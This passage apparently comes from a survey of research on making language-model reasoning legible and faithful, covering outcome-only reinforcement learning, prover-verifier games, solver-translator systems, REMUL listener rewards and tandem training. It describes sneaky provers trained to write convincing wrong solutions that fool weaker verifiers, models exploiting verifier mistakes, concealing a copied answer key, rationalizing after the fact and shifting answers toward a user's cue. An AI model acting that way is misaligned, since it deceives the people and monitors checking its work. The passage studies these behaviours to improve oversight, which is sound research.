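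Since nobody can compute $P^{(HL)}$, their experiment tests legibility instead. They trained three small models on grade-school math, each with both methods and five random seeds. They then cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other language models to guess the answer it led to. These models didn't see the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

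| Model | Solved before training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Legibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

The last column compares versions with similar accuracy. A negative number means readers guessed less well from the reasoning of the model trained by reinforcement learning.

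Sullivan and Koller attribute drift to learning something new. Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often lowered its score by going on to invent and answer another question. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems, and their language changed as they did. This pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from three small models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting ability. The test also depends on where the deciding calculation appears in the text, since a reader can't guess from a step that has been cut.

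The examples of drift are mild. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. Llama trained by reinforcement learning wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30, and concluded that the grooming costs $70. The arithmetic is right, but $100 is the price of the grooming, not the dog. A Gemma model trained by supervised fine-tuning also made an error in its reasoning, writing "15 - 15 = 5" before reaching a correct answer.

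When versions of the same model with different seeds read each other's reasoning, the supervised versions of Llama and Gemma did better than those trained by reinforcement learning. This is partly expected, since the supervised versions had all imitated the same human solutions. Still, a closely related model may not be a reliable monitor, because each training run may produce different patterns of reasoning.

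### Can a weaker model continue the reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller based their test partly on one from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which compared twelve existing models on competition math, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. Three of the paper's measures concern efficiency. Length is the number of tokens or sentences. Redundancy is the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, which a program detects by comparing numerical representations of the sentences' meanings. Backtracking is the number of steps at which the reasoning abandons an earlier approach, as counted by another language model.

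A trace that consists only of "the answer is 5" would do perfectly on all three. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added transfer utility, which measures how much the reasoning helps a weaker model. They give the weaker model the question and the first part of the reasoning, and let it continue to an answer. Repeating this with longer and longer parts gives a curve $\mu(x)$, the weaker model's accuracy after seeing $x$ percent of the reasoning. Transfer utility is the average height of this curve:

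$$\text{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of cutoff points. A second score measures how evenly the points at which the weaker model first succeeds are spread through the reasoning. This catches reasoning that gives the answer away at the start or saves everything important for the end.

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that the highest-performing models produce the least useful reasoning for weaker ones. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve models at 81%, ranked eleventh on transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B ranked second with an accuracy of 58%. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third on transfer utility. The correlation between the models' overall ranks on the two measures is weaker, about −0.17, which is too small to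 mean much with so few models.

The conflict between brevity and transfer utility is clearer. Models that wrote more tended to help the weaker model more, with a correlation of 0.68. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the best on transfer utility but second worst for redundancy. Reasoning that a small model can continue may therefore be tiring for a person to read, but the study didn't test this with human readers.

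On competition math, transfer utility did predict how well a weak model could check the reasoning. When a small model flagged reasoning as wrong, it was right more often if the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was about 0.9 for both natural and planted errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They think this is because checking those answers takes facts that the small models don't know. They also tested three reward models, which developers use to score responses during training. Among correct answers, the scores had almost no relation to transfer utility, so training on them would do little to improve it.

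These results don't isolate the effect of an outcome-only reward, because the twelve models differ in size, data and training, and the study doesn't compare any of them before and after reinforcement learning.

### What the reward selects for

An outcome-only reward selects for valid reasoning to some extent, because a bad method rarely works on every question. Adding eggs to dollars gives the correct $18 when the ducks lay 16 eggs, but it gives $14 instead of $10 when they lay 12. A model trained on many such problems will lose reward if it keeps adding. This protection is weaker when there are few possible answers, as STaR's results on multiple-choice questions show.

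The reward can also favor text that helps the model itself. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with its reasoning for a different question, its original answer became less likely in every set of runs, so the models were using what they had written. But a model can use text that nobody else can follow. If it always reads "the dog" as "the grooming", the mistake doesn't lower its reward.

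Rewarding only correct answers also gives a model no incentive to disclose what influenced its answer, such as a leaked answer key it copied. But the model has no direct incentive to hide the copying either, unlike a model rewarded for convincing a reader.

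## Training reasons that a weaker model can check

In a prover-verifier game, a model called the prover writes solutions, and a weaker model called the verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover's reward during training depends partly on that score.

The game also trains the prover to write convincing wrong solutions, then trains the verifier on them to keep the prover from learning to fool it.

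### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover sends messages to a weak but trusted verifier. Such a system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

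Their game uses yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier for the right answer, but rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is right. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the right answer, $z$ for the prover's message and $p_v$ for the verifier's probabilities, the two models minimize

$$L_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right], \qquad L_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)\right]$$

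When the right answer is "yes", whatever lowers the verifier's loss also lowers the prover's, so the prover benefits from sending evidence the verifier can use. When the right answer is "no", the prover can lower its loss only by misleading the verifier, so the verifier has to learn which evidence to reject.

The outcome depends on which model settles its strategy first. If the prover goes first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, and Anil and colleagues prove that the prover's best strategy is then to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the question before it settles on a strategy, it can give the right answer to that question without learning to check anything. The game works reliably if the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the question and the prover then responds to that rule.

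In one experiment, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares with one plus sign. The verifier had to identify the plus sign's color but could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover was rewarded when the verifier gave one fixed answer, whether or not it was correct. When that answer was correct, the prover learned to send the plus sign's location. Otherwise, it learned to send the location of the patch that looked most like a plus sign of the rewarded color, and the verifier learned to reject these lookalikes.

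Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. It also rejected 99% of false claims when the researchers optimized the messages directly. But a verifier trained with a prover that was always helpful accepted every false claim, since it had received only honest messages and its training gave it no incentive to check them. (The paper's tables label these figures "precision" and their captions "specificity", the share of false claims rejected. Only "specificity" fits, since a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision.)

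### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models and grade-school math. Their verifier reads a whole solution and scores whether its final answer is correct. A single prover model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. Training rewards it for correct and convincing solutions in the helpful role, and for wrong and convincing ones in the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, the model is also prompted to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out.

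Each round of training has four steps:

1. The trainers collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. They train a new verifier to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. They hold this verifier fixed and train a new copy of the starting prover by reinforcement learning, in both roles.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection, and the next round begins.

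Only the collection of solutions carries over between rounds. Training the verifier first follows the order that worked in Anil and colleagues' analysis.

The verifier gives each solution a score $V$. For a correct solution $z^+$ and an incorrect solution $z^-$ to the same problem $x$, its training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(x, z^+) - V(x, z^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A small extra term keeps the scores centered near zero.

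To reward the prover, the trainers take several solutions it wrote to one problem in one role, and subtract their average score from each. If $V'$ is the result, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} c \cdot h \cdot V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while $h$ is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Another small term penalizes the prover for moving too far from its starting point.

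### One round with invented scores

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the egg problem, and the verifier gives them an average score of 0.5. In real training each role has its own batch, but the two rewards are easier to compare when applied to the same four solutions.

| Solution | Score $V$ | $V'$ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, so $18 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
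| The same calculation in binary, so $18 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| The muffins use other eggs: 16 − 3 = 13, so $26 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 16 + 3 + 4 = 23 eggs, so $46 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover becomes more likely to write the plain calculation. In the sneaky role, it becomes more likely to write the $26 solution, the only wrong one that scores above average.

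The $26 solution then goes into the next verifier's training data as an example of a wrong one. Suppose the new verifier scores it −0.9 and the other scores stay the same. The batch's average falls to 0, which puts the $26 solution below average, and its sneaky reward drops from 0.6 to −1. The sneaky prover has to find a different flaw to earn a reward again.

Retraining the verifier on such solutions is meant to stop it from accepting the strongest argument for a wrong answer as readily as the strongest argument for the right one.

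The table also shows that, in the helpful role, the correct binary solution gets a lower reward (−1) than the convincing wrong solution (−0.6). Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately, to prioritize convincingness over correctness. But their proof that the ideal game leads to completeness and soundness assumes that the helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one. The proof also assumes that the prover can produce any text.

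They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which equaled the verifier's score when the answer fit the role and a fixed penalty otherwise. Training went worse, apparently because the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles. A very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training, so a verifier could have scored them by style without checking the math. With the reward in the table, the same kind of classifier had close to chance accuracy by the last round.

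### How the models changed

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to an existing set of grade-school problems, then used half of the combined set for the prover and the other half for the verifier.

In each round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but this took more training steps in later rounds. The flaws in its solutions also became harder to find. In one problem, Alex sells 60% of 120 glasses of lemonade, and the task is to find how many are left. A sneaky solution from early in training discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the families of women who sell it, and the verifier still gave it a high score.

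In a later problem, two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution was orderly and detailed, but it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gave four gallons instead of three, so each roommate paid $100 instead of $75.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers only to attack the verifiers, using three different rewards. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. Two of the attacks succeeded against the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. The researchers acknowledge that these tests can't prove a verifier would withstand every possible attack.

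The method worked for verifiers between about 0.1% and 1.6% of the prover's size. At 0.01%, training became unstable and the solutions filled with empty phrases about "useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A verifier that can solve the problems may also have little need to read the reasoning, since it can compare the solution's answer with its own. But Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each size, so poor settings could also explain the failures.

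### Whether people could check the solutions

In the main human evaluation, 75 people hired to evaluate model outputs made 15,983 judgments. For each judgment, they saw a problem and a solution and had 45 seconds to decide whether the solution was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training and didn't find out whether they were right. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance. They also excluded problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong, about a third of the total in each round.

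The evaluators could reliably judge the starting model's solutions. When the model was trained for correctness alone, its solutions first grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became mostly unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging these highly optimized solutions as judging less optimized ones, and took longer to reach correct judgments. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to spot mistakes. Length alone may explain some of the drop, since a solution that works the problem three times is hard to finish reading in 45 seconds.

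With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the last round, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's. The game therefore made the model more accurate without making its solutions easier or harder to check.

The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people judged solutions from successive rounds in order over about a month, with a minute for each solution. Their accuracy fell, but either fatigue or subtler flaws in the solutions could have caused the drop. In the main study, Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions at random and limited each person to four hours of work to avoid effects like fatigue.

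Text that a small model can check won't necessarily suit people, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that it did. Their evidence covers one kind of easy problem, with solutions in a fairly standard form. It also depends on the prover having started from human-written math, so text that the verifier scores highly may suit readers less when the model's methods are unfamiliar.

### The legibility tax

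The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the tax in Kirchner and colleagues' results at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. OpenAI says the game achieved half the gain from correctness-only training. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

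Part of the legibility tax probably comes from the reward, which is −1 both for nonsense and for a right answer reached by a method the verifier can't follow. The helpful and sneaky provers also share one set of parameters. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think training the sneaky role may have interfered with it.

The size of the tax also depends on which models are compared. Training for correctness could have stopped earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more readable, although Kirchner and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the stopping point. They also think they may have overestimated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader. They suggest that one model could solve the problem without having to write readably, and another could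 rewrite the solution for people.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness alone, froze it, and then trained a translator that reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a verifier to check. A sneaky translator gets the same material plus the correct answer, and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different answer. Training alternates between the translators and the verifier, as in the ordinary game.

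The translator writes four versions of each solution. Let $v'$ be the verifier's score for a version, rescaled so that the four scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The translator's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if its answer differs from the solver's, or } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is right} \\ -v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is wrong} \end{cases}$$

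The last line only partly discourages the translator from making a wrong solution convincing. With four versions, $v'$ can't reach 2, so an above-average score is always penalized less than a below-average one. When the solver is wrong, the translator therefore does best by making its version slightly more convincing than average rather than making the error plain.

Kim and Lee used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the verifier. They tested on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

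| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. Matching was fairly easy, since the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it.

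The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% is harder to interpret. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its checkable solution without any rough work, while the translator could read the solver's rough work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap. They also changed several details of Kirchner and colleagues' method and stopped the ordinary game at its fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

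Kim and Lee observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. In the first version, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. By the eighth round, it calculated 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator wrote essentially the same two steps but answered 126, so the right and wrong solutions differ only in their final line.

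*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two properties that differ in this example. By its definitions, a text is legible if a person can follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or uninformative about the answer. A text has coverage if it contains all the steps a person needs to reach the same answer without working out anything nontrivial. Most people can supply a missing addition, but on a harder problem the missing step could be the one the reader needed to check.

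Roytburg and colleagues found that shorter reasoning tended to help a weaker model less, so the translations' shorter length isn't good evidence that they are easier to check. Kim and Lee have shown that translation can preserve accuracy, but not yet that it makes solutions more legible.

### What a translation can leave out

A translated solution may be easy to check without showing how the solver found its answer. If the solver copies $18 from the leaked answer key, the translator can still write out the proper calculation, and the verifier should give it a high score. Kim and Lee's prompt asks the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward compares only the final answers. They call a translator "faithful" if its answer matches the solver's. An explanation could meet that standard and still be completely unfaithful in the sense used here.

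The ordinary game doesn't solve this problem either, since its reward also doesn't depend on how the prover reached its answer. But in that game the model writes its solution before its answer, so the solution may be the reasoning it used. A translator is given the answer first, so by design its explanation is a post-hoc rationalization.

Separating the solver from the translator has one advantage for faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues warn that optimizing a model's chain of thought directly may make the model more likely to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers don't have to reward the solver's own reasoning for looking good. An auditor can still read the solver's reasoning alongside the translation, although that reasoning may be hard to follow and may not be faithful.

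### When checking the answer is enough

For some purposes, a person can decide whether to accept a model's claim by checking it, without knowing how the model produced it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) call this "verifiability without transparency" in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model writes.

One example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule has conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's $J$ requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check finds one with a probability of at least $1/J$, however persuasive the model's argument for the schedule is.

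That guarantee can require many checks. If one of 20 requirements fails, the organizer needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so it would be better to go through all 20. More checks also create more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the organizer does each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, a perfect schedule has only about a 30% chance of passing 59 checks.

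Other claims allow much stronger checks. To test whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time, so its chance of passing five checks, each with a new random list, is at most about 3%. A person who does each check correctly 98% of the time would still accept a correct product about 90% of the time. A program can check every step of a formal proof exactly.

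The verifiers in prover-verifier games have no comparable guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that models used as judges have biases, such as a preference for longer answers, that a prover could exploit. They would therefore count a model's approval as evidence only if there were a known limit on how likely the model was to accept a false claim, whatever strategy the prover used. Kirchner and colleagues measured how well their verifiers withstood particular attacks, but those results don't establish such a limit.

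So a checkable solution is enough when the answer is right or wrong regardless of how the model got it, the reader can confirm the premises, the check is reliable even against an argument built to deceive, and the reader cares only about this one answer. The egg problem meets all four conditions, even if the solver copied the answer key. But the judge can't check a prediction of reoffending, and the doctor also cares about the next patient.

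### The need for known answers

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers. The trainers use these answers to label the verifier's training examples and to decide whether a prover's answer fits its role. Kim and Lee also give the sneaky translator the correct answer.

Kirchner and colleagues tested a reward for the prover that doesn't use the known answers. They gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for the verifier's score. In each round, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed the collapse in later rounds, but the retraining used the known answers. In the pilot study, people judged these solutions no more accurately in later rounds.

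Even when the correct answers are known, the labels cover only the final answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer still counts as correct, as it did in STaR. Here, though, a verifier that has learned to recognize such reasoning can penalize it with a low score.

When nobody knows the correct answers, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the verifier could rely on whether a model's answers agree with each other or on how convincing they are. But checking for agreement would miss a mistake that the model makes every time, and the sneaky prover learns to make wrong answers convincing. Kirchner and colleagues also hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers will keep doing so on other problems. Neither their experiment nor Kim and Lee's tested this, since both used only grade-school math.

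## Training reasons that another model can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, or Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners, a method whose reward doesn't require known answers. A model called the speaker writes reasoning and an answer. Other models, called listeners, receive only the first part of the reasoning and continue it to their own answers. The speaker earns a point for each listener's answer that matches its own. The method is based on the hypothesis that reasoning other models can follow will also be more faithful.

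### How the listener reward works

For each of the speaker's attempts at a question, the reward takes three steps:

1. A program cuts the speaker's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
2. Three listeners each receive the question and one shortened version at a time, without the speaker's answer, and continue to an answer. This gives nine continuations.
3. The program counts how many of the nine end in the speaker's answer.

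With $a$ for the speaker's answer and $a_j^i$ for the answer that listener $i$ reaches from shortened version $j$, the reward is

$$r_{match} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}(a_j^i = a)$$

The listeners come from the Ministral, Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, and the speaker is a Phi-4 or Qwen3 model. All have about 14 billion parameters, so the listeners are about as capable as the speaker, unlike the verifier in a prover-verifier game. One listener is the same model as the speaker before training.

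Suppose the speaker solves the egg problem in four lines: Janet has 16 eggs; she eats 3, which leaves 13; she bakes with 4, which leaves 9; and 9 × $2 = $18. The listeners might answer as follows.

| Listener | After line 1 | After line 2 | After line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | $18 | $26 | $18 |
| Phi-4 | $26 | $18 | $18 |
| Qwen3 | $18 | $18 | $18 |

In two continuations, a listener assumes that the muffins use other eggs and answers $26. The other seven match the speaker's answer, so the reward is 7.

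In another attempt, the speaker might begin with "The muffins use other eggs, so she sells 13" and answer $26. If all nine continuations also reach $26, the reward is 9. As in DeepSeek-R1's training, the method compares several attempts at one question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If five attempts earn 7, 9, 4, 5 and 5, the average is 6, and training reinforces the wrong answer (9) more strongly than the right one (7).

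### Keeping the answers correct

Training on the listener reward alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points for Qwen3 and 2.2 for Phi-4. One likely reason is that listeners agree more readily on a tempting wrong answer to a hard question than on a right answer that few models reach.

Sivakumaran and colleagues first tried adding a bonus for correctness to the same reward. With $g$ for the correct answer, the combined reward was

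$$r_{bal} = r_{match} + 3 \cdot \mathbb{1}(a = g)$$

They say this rewards the two goals equally, but a correct answer adds only 3 points while the listeners can add 9. If the other four attempts in the example all answer $18, the rewards become 10, 9, 7, 8 and 8. The $26 attempt still scores above the average of 8.4, so training reinforces it.

During training, the correctness part of the combined reward stopped improving, and the listener part rose more slowly than it had when used alone. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict, although a larger bonus might have worked better.

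REMUL therefore trains for the two goals separately. After reinforcement learning with the listener reward, the researchers apply supervised fine-tuning, computing the loss on the answer's tokens but not the reasoning's. They store the changes in an adapter, which they then merge into the model.

This protects the reasoning only in part, because the merged adapter is also active while the model reasons. Cheng and colleagues' mortgage model had a similar problem with its tone adapter. The loss could also weaken the link between reasoning and answer. If the reasoning leads to $26 and the target answer is $18, the loss trains the model to write $18 anyway. On every faithfulness measure that Sivakumaran and colleagues report, models trained with REMUL scored a little below those trained on the listener reward alone.

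### What the training changed

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained on 1,250 questions from five tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. They tested on 120 questions from its harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and also on 3,259 questions about logic puzzles (ZebraLogicBench), 250 murder mysteries (MuSR) and 202 formal-logic questions (FOLIO).

In the main test of faithfulness, the model answers each question twice. The second time, the prompt includes a cue that the user thinks a certain answer is right, and that answer is always the correct one. When the model changes its answer, a program searches the reasoning for phrases such as "you said", "I agree" or "hint". The score, called cue acknowledgment, is the share of changed answers for which the program finds such a phrase. The search doesn't distinguish between reasoning that presents the cue as the reason for the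 answer and reasoning that only mentions it.

These are the results for Qwen3 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard:

| Training | Accuracy | Cue acknowledgment | Acknowledged / changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 56.7% | 34 / 60 |
| Listener reward alone | 28.4% | 61.8% | 34 / 55 |
| Correctness reward alone | 34.5% | 53.8% | 35 / 65 |
| Combined reward | 28.9% | 52.4% | 33 / 63 |
| Reward for acknowledging the cue | 26.1% | 71.2% | 42 / 59 |
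| REMUL | 33.3% | 59.3% | 35 / 59 |

REMUL kept more than half of the correctness reward's accuracy gain and about half of the listener reward's gain in acknowledgment. But the acknowledgment gains look much less impressive as counts, which can be calculated from the percentages and the reported numbers of changed answers. The listener reward left the number of acknowledgments at 34, so its score rose only because fewer answers changed, and REMUL added one acknowledgment.

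The largest test set, ZebraLogicBench, gives better evidence. Acknowledgment rose from 67.3% of 1,247 changed answers to 70.1% of 1,261, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent. REMUL also raised acknowledgment on all four test sets for both speakers, by 2.5 points on average, so it probably has a small real effect. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points for Qwen3 and 1.5 for Phi-4.

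REMUL training made Qwen3 somewhat more likely to admit following the user's opinion, but also more likely to change its answer to match this cue, which it did in 41.8% of cases, up from 38.6%.

Two other tests measure how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning, one by cutting the reasoning short and the other by inserting mistakes into it. REMUL raised Qwen3's average scores on these tests by 0.033 and 0.030, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first result also helps rule out a shortcut, in which a speaker gets all nine matches by stating its answer in the first line. A model that did this could still answer when its reasoning was cut short, which would lower its score on the first test. That score rose on three test sets and fell only slightly on MuSR.

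Roytburg and colleagues checked their continuation test for this problem more directly by leaving out every part of the reasoning in which the correct answer had already appeared. The models' ranking stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Rewarding cue acknowledgment directly gave the highest acknowledgment scores on every test set. But it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on average, and Qwen3 trained this way scored below the untrained model on both other faithfulness tests across all four sets. Because the reward depends only on whether the text mentions the cue, a model can learn to write "you think" more often without making its answer depend more on the rest of its reasoning.

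### When the gains disappeared

Both the number and the variety of listeners mattered. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced the listeners with three copies of the speaker's original model, accuracy on BIG-Bench Extra Hard stayed about the same, at 33.6%, but acknowledgment reached only 57.3%. With a single listener drawn at random, accuracy was 29.2% and acknowledgment 56.1%, both slightly worse than without any training. On ZebraLogicBench, the single listener also lowered accuracy slightly, though acknowledgment still rose by 1.2 points. A single listener gives a noisier reward because the score depends on which model continues the reasoning.

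REMUL's results also depended on the training questions. Its accuracy on FOLIO rose from 75.3% to 77.3% when trained on BIG-Bench Hard, and to 83.0% when trained on FOLIO's own questions. But with FOLIO's questions, acknowledgment fell from 63.0% to 61.3%, below the untrained model. The drop is only roughly two acknowledgments in about 100 changed answers, but the result still provides no evidence that practice on a subject makes a model's reasoning about it more faithful.

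The evidence on legibility is more consistent with the earlier findings about outcome-only rewards. Another language model rated how easy Qwen3's reasoning was to follow, and the average rating rose from 93.2 to 94.1 with REMUL but fell to 91.1 with the correctness reward alone. REMUL also reduced the number of expressions such as "wait" and "hold on" from 4.37 to 3.70 per response on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

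### Agreement around a wrong answer

Sivakumaran and colleagues even define a faithful explanation as one that leads a listener who hasn't seen the speaker's answer to the same conclusion. Such an explanation need not reflect the process that produced the answer. A listener can also reach the speaker's conclusion for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The models that continue the reasoning might solve the question themselves. Three capable models would probably answer $18 to the egg problem without seeing any of it. Comparing attempts at the same question removes some of this effect, because an easy question raises the reward for every attempt.

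This method doesn't remove the effect of habits the models share. Suppose the speaker and the listeners all label any pair of sentences that mentions sleep as a contradiction. The speaker could write a sensible comparison of the two sentences, and the listeners could ignore it and reach the same answer through the shortcut. The listeners also see the whole question, so if the prompt contains a leaked answer key, they can copy it just as the speaker did. Using different families of models helps only as far as their habits differ.

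Reasoning that is easy for another model to follow can also spread mistakes. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) gave five models the same reasoning and measured how often they reached the same answer. One test used 100 medical calculations, each based on a patient's notes. Another model first removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning.

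Sharing the reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%. Average accuracy did not exceed 40% in any condition, so at 66% agreement, the models must have given the same wrong answer at least 26% of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, got 45% right with no written reasoning, but only 24% when it followed bad reasoning from a much smaller model.

Agreement can also grow without accuracy improving. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning on these calculations. Afterwards, other models given its reasoning agreed with each other 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. A Llama model trained the same way improved on both measures.

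In a survey, 15 researchers also tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement. The survey compared only four sources of reasoning, but it suggests that a listener reward could make explanations more plausible, whether or not they are correct or faithful.

### Taking turns with a weaker model

Rewarding correct answers that two models write together avoids the problem of models agreeing on wrong ones. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) has a frozen weaker model help write each solution. A virtual coin toss decides which model writes each word, and training then makes solutions that end in a correct answer more likely. The stronger model therefore has to write text that the weaker one can continue at any point without ruining the result, but the method again needs known answers.

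West and colleagues tried this on grade-school math with two versions of Llama 2. The stronger one solved 39% of the test problems and the weaker one 24%. The stronger model had learned from its training data to repeat each calculation in double angle brackets, a notation the weaker model didn't use. Within 20 updates, the share of the stronger model's solutions with this notation fell from 99% to 0%, while its accuracy fell to 33%.

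The same training without a partner left the notation at 99% but still lowered accuracy to 34%. So the partner caused the change in notation but probably not most of the loss in accuracy. When the partner wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the stronger model switched to that language within 80 updates.

These results show that a model adapts its reasons to the model that continues them, and such reasons may not be what a person needs. A calculation repeated in brackets is odd to read but easy to check.

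Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to competition math with a more recent model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They worry that reasoning becomes harder to follow as models become more capable, and cite GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that planned its moves in a set of puzzle games using its own algebraic shorthand. In their version, the partner is a frozen copy of the model from before training. They switch between the models at word boundaries because, if switches happened only at the ends of sentences, a model could avoid them by never ending a sentence.

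In the test, the trained model and its partner took turns, switching after every reasoning step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts. "Surprise" measures how poorly the partner predicts the trained model's reasoning.

| Training | Alone | With partner | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, best version | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
| Correctness only, step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
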